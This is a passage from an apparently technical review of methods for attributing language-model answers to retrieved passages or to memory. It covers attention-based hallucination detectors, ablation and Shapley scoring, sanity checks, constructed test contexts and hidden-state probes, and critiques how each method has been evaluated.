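*A* is the average attention weight per token. If a head puts 60% of its attention on 1,000 context tokens and 40% on the 20 answer tokens written so far, the averages are 0.0006 and 0.02. The ratio is then only about 0.03, even though most of the attention went to the context. The ratio is therefore useful only for comparing one part of an answer with another.

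*LEMON* (2026) presents a newer monitor based on attention maps, which calculates the same ratio over the entire prompt. Attention to the question or instructions therefore counts as looking back, even if the head did not attend to the passages.

Chuang and colleagues generated summaries and answers with Llama-2-7B, had GPT-4o mark the unsupported parts, and trained a simple classifier on the ratios from all 1,024 attention heads. They measured its AUC, which is how often it ranked a supported piece of text above an unsupported one. Guessing would score 0.5. A classifier trained on question answering scored 0.91 on new questions and 0.85 on summaries.

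Those scores apply when someone has already marked where each supported or unsupported part begins and ends. When the classifier had to check every stretch of eight tokens, which is closer to real use, its score on summaries fell to 0.66. That still beat a classifier trained on hidden states, which scored about 0.58.

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to improve the model's writing. They had Llama-2-7B generate eight candidates for each stretch of text and kept the one the classifier scored highest. This reduced the number of summaries with unsupported content from 510 in 1,000 to 414. A text-based entailment model did about as well at choosing candidates, but it was trained on far more data.

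ReDeEP, the method developed by Sun and colleagues, adds a signal for memory. It combines two scores:

- The context score takes the 10% of context tokens to which a head attends most and measures how similar their hidden states are to that of the token being written.
- The memory score looks at the feed-forward layers, the components in which researchers believe models store much of their knowledge. It converts the hidden state before and after each of these layers into probabilities for the next token, and measures how much they differ.

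A high memory score and a low context score count as signs of unsupported text. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for supported answers than for unsupported ones.

Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies, and neither measures reliance directly. If a passage repeats what the model learned in training, the context score may be high even though the model would have written the same thing without the passage. The memory score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but the layer might do that by processing the passage instead of recalling a fact.

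On RAGTruth, the basic version of ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.73 with Llama-2-7B. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found that this score was mostly an artifact of the dataset's mix of tasks, which are question answering, summarization and writing descriptions from structured data. Llama-2-7B made unsupported statements in 86% of the descriptions, compared with about half of the other responses. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71.

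Within each task, ReDeEP scored 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40, worse than guessing, for descriptions. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied settings chosen for RAGTruth to another dataset, Dolly, with Llama-3-8B, the AUC was 0.50. Four other detectors based on internal signals did little better than chance when trained on RAGTruth and tested on a different set of questions.

ReDeEP also scales poorly to long contexts. Chen and colleagues point out that it has to store the full table of attention weights, which grows with the square of the text's length. A context ten times longer needs a hundred times as much storage. A later section covers classifiers trained to distinguish memory from context.

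### From a removed sentence to a head

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, start with ablation and then look inside the model. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and keeps the answer fixed, as leave-one-out does. But instead of recording only the probability of the actual answer, it compares the probabilities of every possible token:

score of a sentence = Σ JSD(probabilities with the sentence, probabilities without it)

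The sum covers every token in the answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is similar to the KL divergence in MIRAGE, but it has the same value whichever distribution comes first, and it has a fixed maximum.

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD with four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, checking whether the top-scoring sentence was marked as evidence in the dataset. They report an average improvement of about 10.7% over earlier methods, including ContextCite and MIRAGE. Like the human annotations used to test MIRAGE, these marks show which sentences support the answer, but the model may have used others.

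ARC-JSD's claimed speedup of up to three times depends on which version of ContextCite it is compared with. Contexts in MuSiQue average about 94 sentences, so ARC-JSD needs roughly 95 runs. That is about a third of the 256 runs used by the slower version tested, but about three times the 32 used by the faster one. Because ARC-JSD removes one sentence at a time, it should also have the same trouble with duplicates as leave-one-out.

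The second stage removes the top-scoring sentence and identifies the attention heads and feed-forward layers whose outputs change the most. It compares them using the logit lens, which converts each component's output into probabilities for the next token, as if the model stopped there. This shows which components respond to the sentence, but not that the answer depended on a particular head, because later layers may ignore or cancel that head's output.

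### Mapping failures as graphs

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to follow information through the whole model. They draw an attribution graph for each answer, in which each node represents one token at one layer. An arrow from one node to another means that the first contributed to the second, and the arrow's weight shows how much.

The real model is too complicated to divide into separate contributions like this, so the graph describes a simplified copy in which contributions add up. The copy replaces each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a component trained to imitate the layer with only a few units active at a time. It also fixes the attention weights and the rescaling in layer normalization at the values they had when the model wrote the answer.

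Because the graph holds attention weights fixed, it can show what a head moved from a passage but not why the head attended to that passage. Edin and colleagues similarly criticize gradient methods that treat attention as constant, because these methods may discard crucial information.

Guo and colleagues built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B. Graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, with influence spread over more nodes. In graphs of incorrect answers, influence was concentrated in a few nodes and more of the activity was in early layers.

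Guo and colleagues also studied 667 questions with both useful and distracting retrieved passages. When the model answered correctly, more of the influence passed between words of the question, especially in the early layers. When it answered incorrectly, more passed directly from the question to the parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. They interpret this as the model relying on text that looks relevant before it has properly processed the question.

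To test this idea, the researchers changed the model's attention as it wrote. In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, about 34 more correct answers. This is better evidence than the graphs alone, but they seem to have tested the change on the same 667 questions they used to devise it, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

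A detector trained on the graphs was 11.53% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. That is a weak baseline, and a text-based check of whether the passages support the answer would have been a more useful comparison. Guo and colleagues call the answers the detector flags "unfaithful", but they trained it to predict whether an answer is correct, so a correct answer from memory would count as faithful even if the passages didn't support it.

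### What each method has been checked against

| Method | Main standard in its tests | What it needs to assess a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | Ablation | Attention weights |
| GIM | Ablation | Gradients |
| MIRAGE | People's judgments of support | Token probabilities and gradients |
| ARC-JSD | Sentences marked as evidence | Probabilities for every possible token |
| Lookback Lens | GPT-4o's labels of unsupported text | Attention weights |
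| ReDeEP | People's labels of unsupported text | Attention weights and hidden states |
| Attribution graphs | Whether the answer was correct | Internal activations and trained transcoders |

AT2 and GIM have the same limits as ablation, such as low scores for passages that repeat what the model already knows, because their developers judged them by how well they predict the effects of ablation. MIRAGE and ARC-JSD also have these limits because they use ablation to produce their scores. The tests of the other three methods don't measure reliance.

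Nearly all these methods need the model's weights, so they work on open models or inside the company that runs a closed one. ARC-JSD's ranking of sentences is an exception, because it could run on a closed service that returned the full set of probabilities for an answer the user supplied. Finding which attention heads and layers are involved would still require the weights.

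## How can an attribution method be tested when the true source is unknown?

No record exists of which passages a model used, so every test of an attribution method compares its scores with a substitute for that record. Even someone with full access to the model's weights and hidden states has to interpret them, and that interpretation itself needs testing. The usual substitutes are passages that people marked as evidence, the effect of removing passages, and contexts that researchers build so that they know where the answer is.

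### Agreement with people

Human annotations show which passages support an answer, so an attribution method that matches them gives plausible explanations. But a method might match them without examining the model at all.

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same scores against the evidence people had marked and against the effect of removing sources. The paper's method, also called OmniTrace, adds up the attention that an answer's tokens give to each source. One test used 400 questions about long documents. Each question came with 15 quotes (text passages and images), and people had marked about a fifth of the quotes as evidence. The last column below shows how much more the answer's log-probability per token fell when the researchers hid a method's top two quotes than when they hid two random ones.

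| Method | Marked quote scores above an unmarked one | Top quote is a marked one | Extra drop from hiding the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 76% | 53% | 0.22 |
| Leave-one-out | 72% | 66% | 0.37 |
| ContextCite | 74% | 64% | 0.39 |
| OmniTrace | 83% | 70% | 0.35 |

Embedding similarity, which only compares the meaning of each quote with that of the answer, beat leave-one-out and ContextCite in the first column, but the quotes it chose had much less effect on the model's answer.

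Hiding the quotes that people had marked caused an extra drop of 0.21, less than hiding OmniTrace's top two. With another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the marked quotes caused the larger extra drop, 0.33 compared with 0.11 for OmniTrace's. People's marks are therefore a better guide to reliance for some models than for others, and a causal test is needed to tell which.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-marked evidence, so that human intuition doesn't affect the result. This is right for measuring what a model relies on, but agreement with people is still the better test for a tool that helps readers find supporting text.

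### Removal tests favor removal methods

The top-*k* drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), both defined earlier, test attribution scores by removing passages. This gives an advantage to methods that also compute their scores by removing passages.

Trinh and colleagues compared methods on two sets of search questions. AttriBoT had the largest drop when only the top passage was removed, and ContextCite had the highest LDS. Each method did best on the measure that most resembles it, since AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out and LDS uses random subsets, as ContextCite does. Neither measure predicts how well a method works on facts the model already learned in training, as the next section shows.

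Yan and colleagues treat leave-one-out and ContextCite as a practical upper bound because both use the same hiding operation as the test that scores them. AT2 has a similar advantage over untrained attention because it learns from ablations.

Some tests are circular. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether a method's scores add up to the total change in the model's output. Shapley values add up to this total by construction, so passing the test is no evidence that they credit the right passage.

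One could defend removal tests by arguing that reliance means the effect of removal, so they measure the right thing. A method can also fail these tests. LDS uses fresh subsets, and ContextCite would score badly if the effects of removing individual sentences didn't roughly add up.

This is a good defense as long as removing a source shows how much the answer relies on it. The two *Magic Flute* passages repeat each other, so removing only the top one causes the same tiny drop that leave-one-out measured. The test therefore confirms the leave-one-out score, but neither measures the much larger drop from removing both passages together.

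Researchers can partly avoid this circularity by checking whether the scores are useful for another task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to remove the less important parts of the context, and the model's answers improved. This suggests that the scores separate useful text from unhelpful text, but it doesn't show that the original answers relied on the text AT2 kept.

A fair removal test also has to remove the same amount of text for every method. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found two tests that don't. One keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. If one method's scores average 0.3 and another's average 0.6, the second keeps about twice as many words, so the model's output may stay closer to the original even if the second method chose worse words.

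Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. With this correction, their own method did well at finding words whose removal changed the output. No method consistently did best on the reverse test, which keeps the high-scoring words and removes the rest.

### When deletion creates strange text

Deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. If the answer's probability then falls, it may be because the model needed the deleted words or because the remaining text is unfamiliar.

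Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often this happens with Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They calculated how improbable 200 ordinary sentences from film reviews were according to the model, and set a cutoff that only 1% of them exceeded. Then they altered between 10% and 50% of the words in each sentence, starting with those that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted how many altered sentences exceeded the cutoff. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

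| Change to the top-ranked words | Unusual for the instruction-tuned model | Unusual for a model fine-tuned on the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replaced with a mask marker | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Rewritten fluently by another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to the models behind chatbots, had far more trouble with deletions. The choice of replacement also changed which attribution methods ranked best. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings were similar whichever of three models rewrote the text, but differed widely among the cruder replacements.

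Removing a whole passage should be less disruptive than removing scattered words, because a prompt with four search results is as normal as one with five. Filling the gap can be more disruptive than leaving it. Yan and colleagues replaced every token of a text passage with the same average vector. The log-probability of the answer fell by 1.70 per token whichever passage they replaced, which is equivalent to dividing a typical token's probability by about 5.5. When they used blank tokens instead, it fell by only 0.03. A test that used the average vector would therefore have mostly measured the damage done by the filler.

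*ICE* (2026) compared two methods of altering the text in 28 combinations of model and dataset. In five of them, attention scores were at least weakly faithful under one method but no better than random under the other. The largest difference was 44 percentage points. The paper recommends reporting both results and trusting them when they agree, which is sensible, although both methods can have the same fault.

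Another remedy is to train the model on altered text so that such text is no longer unlike its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if training covered the kinds of altered input that define it. This suits a developer building a new model. Retraining an existing model produces a different one, however, and *ICE* argues that an auditor should evaluate the model in use.

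### Randomizing the weights

One check works without removing anything or knowing the true source. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers and recalculated the attribution scores. The randomized model has lost everything it learned, so scores that depend on what it learned should change.

They applied the check to methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a model's classification, randomizing the layers one after another from the output backward. Plain gradients passed because their pictures changed. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, failed because it produced almost the same picture even when every layer was random. Its pictures resembled those of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. The pictures had looked convincing because outlines often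 match the objects a person would point to.

Keyword similarity between a question and a passage would fail a weight-randomization check, because it doesn't use the model's weights. Leave-one-out would almost certainly pass. The check is more informative for attention, which could simply reflect length. OmniTrace's scores have a correlation of 0.51 with the size of a quote, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out. A model with random weights would probably also give larger quotes more attention in total, so randomizing the weights could show how much of a score comes from size alone.

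Passing the randomization check rules out only one fault, since a method that assigned scores at random would also pass. Whether a method passes can also depend on how researchers compare the old and new scores. For one image method in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the scores before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, which suggests the method failed. But the highest-scoring tenth of image patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce, which suggests it passed.

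*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity check also depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed too when the check used newly designed tasks.

### Two documents that contain the answer

Researchers can also build a context in which they know where the answer is. The planted instructions in the TracLLM tests are one example, but they are easier to find than ordinary facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, built a harder test from questions with several correct answers. For each question, they chose two documents with different correct answers, added padding documents, and shuffled them all. A good method should rank the two chosen documents above the padding.

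They scored the methods by AUC, which here is the share of chosen-padding document pairs in which the chosen document scores higher. Suppose two chosen documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and two padding documents score 0.6 and 0.1. The chosen document scores higher in three of the four pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Padding | Total documents | Keyword similarity | Embedding similarity | Leave-one-out |
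|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 24 | Nearly 1.000 | Nearly 1.000 | 0.829 |
| Same topic, but without an answer | 3 | 0.444 | 0.484 | 0.876 |

The order reverses because both kinds of similarity compare each document with the question. If the question is about *The Magic Flute* and the padding is about taxes and football, the two right documents can be found with any measure of topic. If the padding is about the opera's costumes and singers, every document matches the question. A search system had retrieved that padding because it resembled the question, so similarity was of little use in telling it apart from the right documents.

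Leave-one-out measures a document's effect on the answer, and a page about costumes may affect an answer about a premiere date as little as a page about taxes does. The two rows also differ in the number of documents, but that doesn't explain the reversal, because leave-one-out scored 0.824 with 24 documents on the same topic, almost the same as with unrelated padding. The near-perfect scores for similarity in the first row therefore resulted from easy padding.

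Another version of the test used padding that repeated the correct answers. Since several choices could then be right, Liu and colleagues measured what share of the chosen documents' answers appeared in each method's top two. Leave-one-out reached 0.792, against about 0.65 for a random ranking. ContextCite beat the random ranking by 0.105, and keyword similarity did slightly worse than random. Leave-one-out's lead was modest, as its weakness with duplicates would suggest.

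They also replaced documents with neutral text of the same length instead of deleting them, so that later documents kept their positions. The gain over a random ranking was 0.134, close to the 0.144 for deletion. This is some evidence that deleting whole documents doesn't distort the results much.

A monitor needs a yes-or-no verdict, so Liu and colleagues set a threshold that 5% of the unrelated documents exceeded. They then tested it on documents that were on the same topic but didn't contain an answer. Up to 37% of these exceeded the threshold when the model wrote a new answer for each context, but the rate stayed close to 5% when the answer was fixed.

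Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to longer, more cautious answers in larger contexts, which change the scores per token. Some of the 37% may not be errors, because a page about costumes could have influenced the wording of a new answer. But in normal use a model always writes its answer from the context it has, so the low error rate with a fixed answer may not apply to a monitor in use.

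Liu and colleagues also propose a search system built on leave-one-out, so they have an interest in its success. The system has the model answer several times and uses the scores to choose which documents to supply next. It found 1.4 percentage points more of the correct answers with leave-one-out scores than when it assumed the model had used every document, but the gain disappeared when it used embedding similarity instead. This supports the ranking in the table, though the benefit is small. The complete system found about as many answers as working down the search results, but needed roughly 11 documents instead of 25.

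### Does a larger context dilute each passage?

In the same experiments, the share of documents in use fell as the context grew. Liu and colleagues give an elasticity of −0.68, meaning that the share is proportional to the number of documents raised to that power. Doubling the number of documents therefore multiplies the share by about 0.62.

The number of documents in use still rises as more are supplied. By this rule, a model that used half of six documents would use 31% of twelve, or 3.7 instead of 3. With ordinary search results, the elasticity was between −0.43 and −0.67, depending on how much the documents repeated one another. When no two documents repeated an answer, the share in use fell from 56% of 2 documents to 20% of 24, so the number in use grew from about one to about five.

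Liu and colleagues call this dilution a fundamental limit of language models, but the share can also fall because a model correctly ignores unhelpful documents. If only two documents are useful, a model that used exactly those two, however many it was given, would have an elasticity of −1. Search results also get worse further down the list. In the ASQA question set, 47% of the top five documents contained a correct answer, compared with 21% of those ranked 11th to 30th. Some of the decline is therefore desirable, and the elasticity doesn't distinguish it from decline caused by missing useful passages.

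Whatever its cause, dilution prevents a monitor from using the same threshold for every context. In Liu and colleagues' system, a document counts as used if its share of the total score exceeds 0.555 × *k*^−0.633, where *k* is the number of documents. This threshold is about 20% for five documents and 7% for 24.

### The right document may not be the one the model used

Researchers who build such a context know which documents contain the answer, but not which ones the model used. If the model learned in training that *The Magic Flute* premiered in 1791, it might ignore both chosen documents. Leave-one-out would then correctly give them low scores and fail the test. MIRAGE had the same problem with human annotations. A similarity measure would get a perfect score for picking documents that had no effect. Leave-one-out's AUC of 0.829 may therefore understate its accuracy by an unknown amount.

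The labels can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues counted a document as containing an answer if the words of an accepted answer appeared in it consecutively. If the accepted answer was 1791, a costume catalog with an item of that number would count. Their method also needed questions with at least four documents that contained an answer, and only about a fifth of the questions in ASQA and a third of those in QAMPARI, the other dataset, met that requirement. Questions whose answer appears in only one document may give different results.

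Changing a fact in the retrieved passages helps rule out the model's memory as the source of its answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model gives the false value, it almost certainly took it from the passages, but if it repeats the original value, it used its memory.

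The results depend on how researchers edit the passages. When Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, the measured rate of answers from memory roughly doubled. Larger changes also raised the rate for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave both the original and the false value and flagged the source as apparently wrong, which it would have had no reason to do with the original text.

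Abbas and colleagues replaced the true value with the same false one in every passage that contained it. An answer with the false value therefore shows that the model used the context, but it doesn't show which passage the model used. Changing the value in only one passage would identify the source more precisely. But that passage would then contradict the others, and the model may treat it differently than if they all agreed.

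## Can a monitor tell reading from remembering?

Changing a date in the retrieved passages shows which source a model uses when the passages conflict with its memory. In ordinary use the two often agree, because search systems fetch pages much like the ones the model trained on. A monitor then has to work out whether a date such as 1791 came from the passages or from memory, when either could have supplied it.

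### When every score is small

Suppose again that passages A and B both give 1791 as the year *The Magic Flute* premiered, but this time the model learned the date in training. The log-probability of its answer is −0.30 (about 74%) with no passage, −0.25 (about 78%) with either passage alone and −0.20 (about 82%) with both. The table compares this model with the earlier one, which hadn't learned the date in training.

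| | Model that doesn't know the date | Model that knows the date |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with no passage | −3.00 | −0.30 |
| Log-probability with one | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Log-probability with both | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gain from each passage alone | 2.75 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value of each | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| Effect of removing both | 2.80 | 0.10 |

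For the model that can give the date without the passages, every method scores each passage at 0.05, although both support the answer. An irrelevant passage, such as one about the opera's costumes, might score about the same.

Leave-one-out gives 0.05 in both columns, so it can't distinguish a passage that repeats another passage from one that repeats the model's memory. The methods in the rows below it can, because they use the run with no passages.

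Trinh and colleagues give an example from software documentation. A passage correctly states that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library, but it gets a low score because the model can already produce this fact without it. A system that discarded low-scoring passages would throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

### Putting evidence into the weights

Trinh and colleagues tested attribution methods on facts a model remembers by controlling what the model knew. They fine-tuned three open models (trained them further on chosen documents) and compared the attribution scores before and after.

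Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents the researchers held back. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance, then merged the chosen six in shuffled order into one continuous text.

The models did learn the material from fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B's accuracy without any passages rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

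The researchers tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley with four new metrics:

- The base-model context attribution score (BCS) measures whether a method's top passages are both sufficient and necessary for the original model to answer correctly. Suppose accuracy is 40% with no passages, 80% with all six, 60% with only the top one and 50% with the other five. The top passage alone provides half of the 40-point gain, and removing it loses three-quarters of the gain. BCS is the square root of 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.61.
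- Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. It measures how much the two rankings overlap in their top one, top two and so on, with each step counting half as much as the one before. Identical rankings score 1.
- The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so a method needs to do well on both.
- Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as coming from the fine-tuning documents or from the others. Guessing would score 0.5.

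CAC ranged from only 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3, so some of the rankings had little in common. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine comparisons, but its CAC was among the lowest. No method's APS exceeded 0.48. The best SSP was TokenShapley's 0.52 with Llama-3-8B, hardly better than guessing.

This did not show up in the usual metrics. With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite had an almost perfect LDS of 0.97 on TyDi QA but a CAC of 0.42 on the cybersecurity questions. As the previous section explained, LDS favors methods that resemble it, and ContextCite is one. TokenShapley showed the reverse pattern with Qwen3-8B. Its LDS on HotpotQA was just 0.12, yet it had the best APS of the four methods when the researchers counted the top three passages.

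### Is a low score a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank passages the same way after fine-tuning, because a passage that contributes to the answer still contributes when the model has also learned its content. But if reliance means that the answer depended on the passage, a low score is correct whenever the model would have given the same answer without it. Fine-tuning changes the model, so its answers depend less on some of the passages than they did before.

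A perfect measure of reliance would therefore have a low CAC. Suppose fine-tuning moved the three familiar passages below the three unfamiliar ones and changed nothing else. If the original ranking had mixed the two groups at random, CAC would average about 0.5. Scores from the three log-probability methods did fall after fine-tuning, as they should if they measure reliance.

SSP has a similar problem. Its labels record whether a passage was in the fine-tuning documents, not whether the answer relied on that passage. It also uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without passages, so removing any of the six passages may make little difference to its answer.

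The researchers turned AttriBoT's scores into labels by counting a passage as context if it had at least a sixth of the total score, and as memory otherwise. An unfamiliar passage that had no effect on the answer would therefore count as memory, which SSP marks as wrong even though the low score was right. The near-chance results show that attribution scores can't identify which passages a model trained on, but not that the scores are wrong about reliance.

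The warning about discarding evidence still holds, because a low score doesn't show whether a passage supports the answer. Someone who wants passages that readers can use to verify the answer should use a support check.

The run without passages helps explain a low score, but it has limits. Abbas and colleagues used their swapped facts to test how well ten methods tell whether an answer came from memory or followed the passages. Leave-one-out had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without passages averaged 0.79 at the token that states the disputed fact, but about 0.7 or less over a whole sentence, presumably because most of the words in a sentence don't depend on the fact.

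Nearly all of this signal came from the run without passages, which shows how confident the model was before receiving them. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector measures what the model had already learned rather than what it used to answer. They also consider the detector too inaccurate to act on, because only 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could check came from memory.

### Training a classifier on clear cases

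Another approach is to collect answers that could have come from only one source and train a classifier to recognize the difference in the model's hidden states. Brink and colleagues built a dataset called AttriWiki for this purpose. Their process works as follows:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and pick a name in it, such as that of an opera's librettist.
2. Ask the model for the name in three different ways, without the passage.
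3. If the model gets it right at least once, delete the name from the passage. The model now has to recall it.
4. If the model never gets it right, leave the name in and delete a different one. The model now has to read it.
5. Add the start of a sentence, such as "The librettist is called", and record the hidden states as the model completes it.

Step 4 deletes a different name because otherwise only the memory examples would have gaps, and a classifier could learn to detect those gaps. The process produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

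The main probe, a simple classifier, takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all the layers and draws a straight boundary between the two groups. Its F1 was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the answer. The best version reached 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording explains some of the difference between the groups but not most of it.

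Without retraining, the probe was also right for 92–99% of the examples from the datasets SQuAD, where the model had to read a passage, and WebQuestions, where it had no passage and had to use memory. These results are less impressive than they look, because a program that only checked whether there was a passage would have been right every time.

Brink and colleagues therefore gave the models questions they could answer from memory, along with unrelated passages. The probe attributed 92% of these answers to memory, so it doesn't simply detect that a passage is present.

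A harder test used unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer's exact words. The main probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex version's score fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The probes apparently respond partly to whether the answer appears in the context. Some of the drop may also come from incorrect labels, since a model could have copied the answer from a passage that was meant to be irrelevant.

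When passages contradicted what the model had learned in training, the probe's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an older classifier that other researchers had trained on such conflicts.

### The cost of using the wrong source

Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's output with whether the answers were correct. They gave the model random passages for questions it could answer from memory and the right passages for questions it couldn't, so each question had one appropriate source.

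When the model needed its memory, the error rate was up to about 70% higher if the probe attributed the answer to the passage rather than to memory. When the model needed the passage, the error rate was only about 30% higher if the probe attributed the answer to memory.

This supports monitoring which source a model uses, but the probe's output doesn't confirm which one it used. An unrelated passage might cause both unusual hidden states and more mistakes, whichever source the model used. Many answers were also wrong even when the model used the appropriate source. For the airline chatbot, the probe might help an engineer tell whether the model ignored a policy or misread it, but the engineer would still need to check the answer.

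### What the probe reports when both sources have the answer

AttriWiki's examples each have only one usable source, so they leave out the most common case for a monitor, where the model could answer from memory and the passage also contains the answer. Brink and colleagues tested this case separately, and the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context.

This rules out the possibility that the probe learned to detect familiar names. It could have done so because all the memory examples in AttriWiki are about names the model knew and all the context examples are about names it didn't. But then it would have attributed these answers to memory.

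No true labels exist to check the probe's verdicts against, so we can't conclude that the models read 87.1% of the answers from the passages. The probe could be responding to whether the passage contains the answer, as the test with unrelated passages suggests.

Leave-one-out would probably give the same passages low scores, because the models could answer without them. That wouldn't contradict the probe, which is meant to identify how the model produced the answer, while leave-one-out measures whether the model needed the passage to produce it. Similarly, a person can look up a phone number and read it while dialing, even if she could have dialed it from memory.

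### Comparing hidden states with and without the document

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) look for a sign that a document was already familiar to the model. The blind spot is that an answer from memory can be identical to one from the context. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), takes its name from research on how people distinguish things they perceived from things they imagined.

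CRM runs the model with and without a document and computes the difference between the two sets of hidden states at the last token of the prompt. In each layer, it measures how far this difference extends along the direction in which such differences vary most. A classifier uses these numbers, one per layer, to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

The tests covered nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 250 Wikipedia passages for each. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for standard methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text.

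Even a perfect score would not show whether a model read an answer or remembered it, because a model can read a document that it has also trained on. It can also know a fact, such as the date of a famous opera, without having trained on a particular page that states it, because many other pages state it too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that CRM doesn't establish which source any single answer used. In their view, familiarity makes an answer from memory possible, and the detector is a first step.

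### Did the detector recognize dates instead?

The Wikipedia passages came from WikiMIA, a benchmark introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). Its "members", which are meant to have been in the training data, are pages about older events, and its "non-members" are pages about events after a model's training. According to *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), the members date from before 2017 and the non-members from 2023 onward.

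A program can separate these groups without querying a language model. Das and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts, and it identified 94.7% of members while mislabeling 5% of non-members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, did the same for several benchmarks and found that the most useful words for telling the groups apart in WikiMIA were years, such as "2014" and "2023".

CRM compares hidden states with and without the document, so its measurements can also reflect the document's content, including any years it mentions. Its results follow the same pattern as those of the word counts:

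| Benchmark | How its groups differ | AUC of word counts | AUC of CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Date of the events | 0.99 | 0.71–0.95 |
| BookMIA | Date of the books | 0.94 | 0.84–0.97 |
| MIMIR, Wikipedia part | Random split | 0.52 | 0.49–0.55 |

Yu and colleagues instead attribute the collapse on MIMIR to its members and non-members coming from different collections of text, and conclude that CRM works only when the two groups are otherwise similar. But Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), who created MIMIR for *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, took both groups from the same collection, the Pile, with members from its training portion and non-members from its test portion. A difference between collections would also normally make the groups easier to separate, as a difference in dates does.

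BookMIA is not conclusive evidence for CRM. Yu and colleagues treat it as a comparison between books inside and outside a training collection, but Das and colleagues point out that the books outside the collection were all first published in 2023 or later. The word-count classifier could use formatting differences, such as how contractions appear, to tell the two groups apart.

CRM passed several other checks. Its AUC changed by no more than 0.06 when the researchers replaced the non-members with pages on topics similar to the members', and it fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the labels. But neither result rules out dates as the explanation, because two pages about elections can be nine years apart, and shuffling the labels removes any real difference between the groups, including dates.

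The failure on MIMIR isn't conclusive evidence for the date explanation either. MIMIR's labels are reliable for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Llama, Mistral and Qwen trained on, and their training data may include both groups. WikiMIA has the same weakness, because the models in the study came out in 2024 and may have trained on pages about events in 2023.

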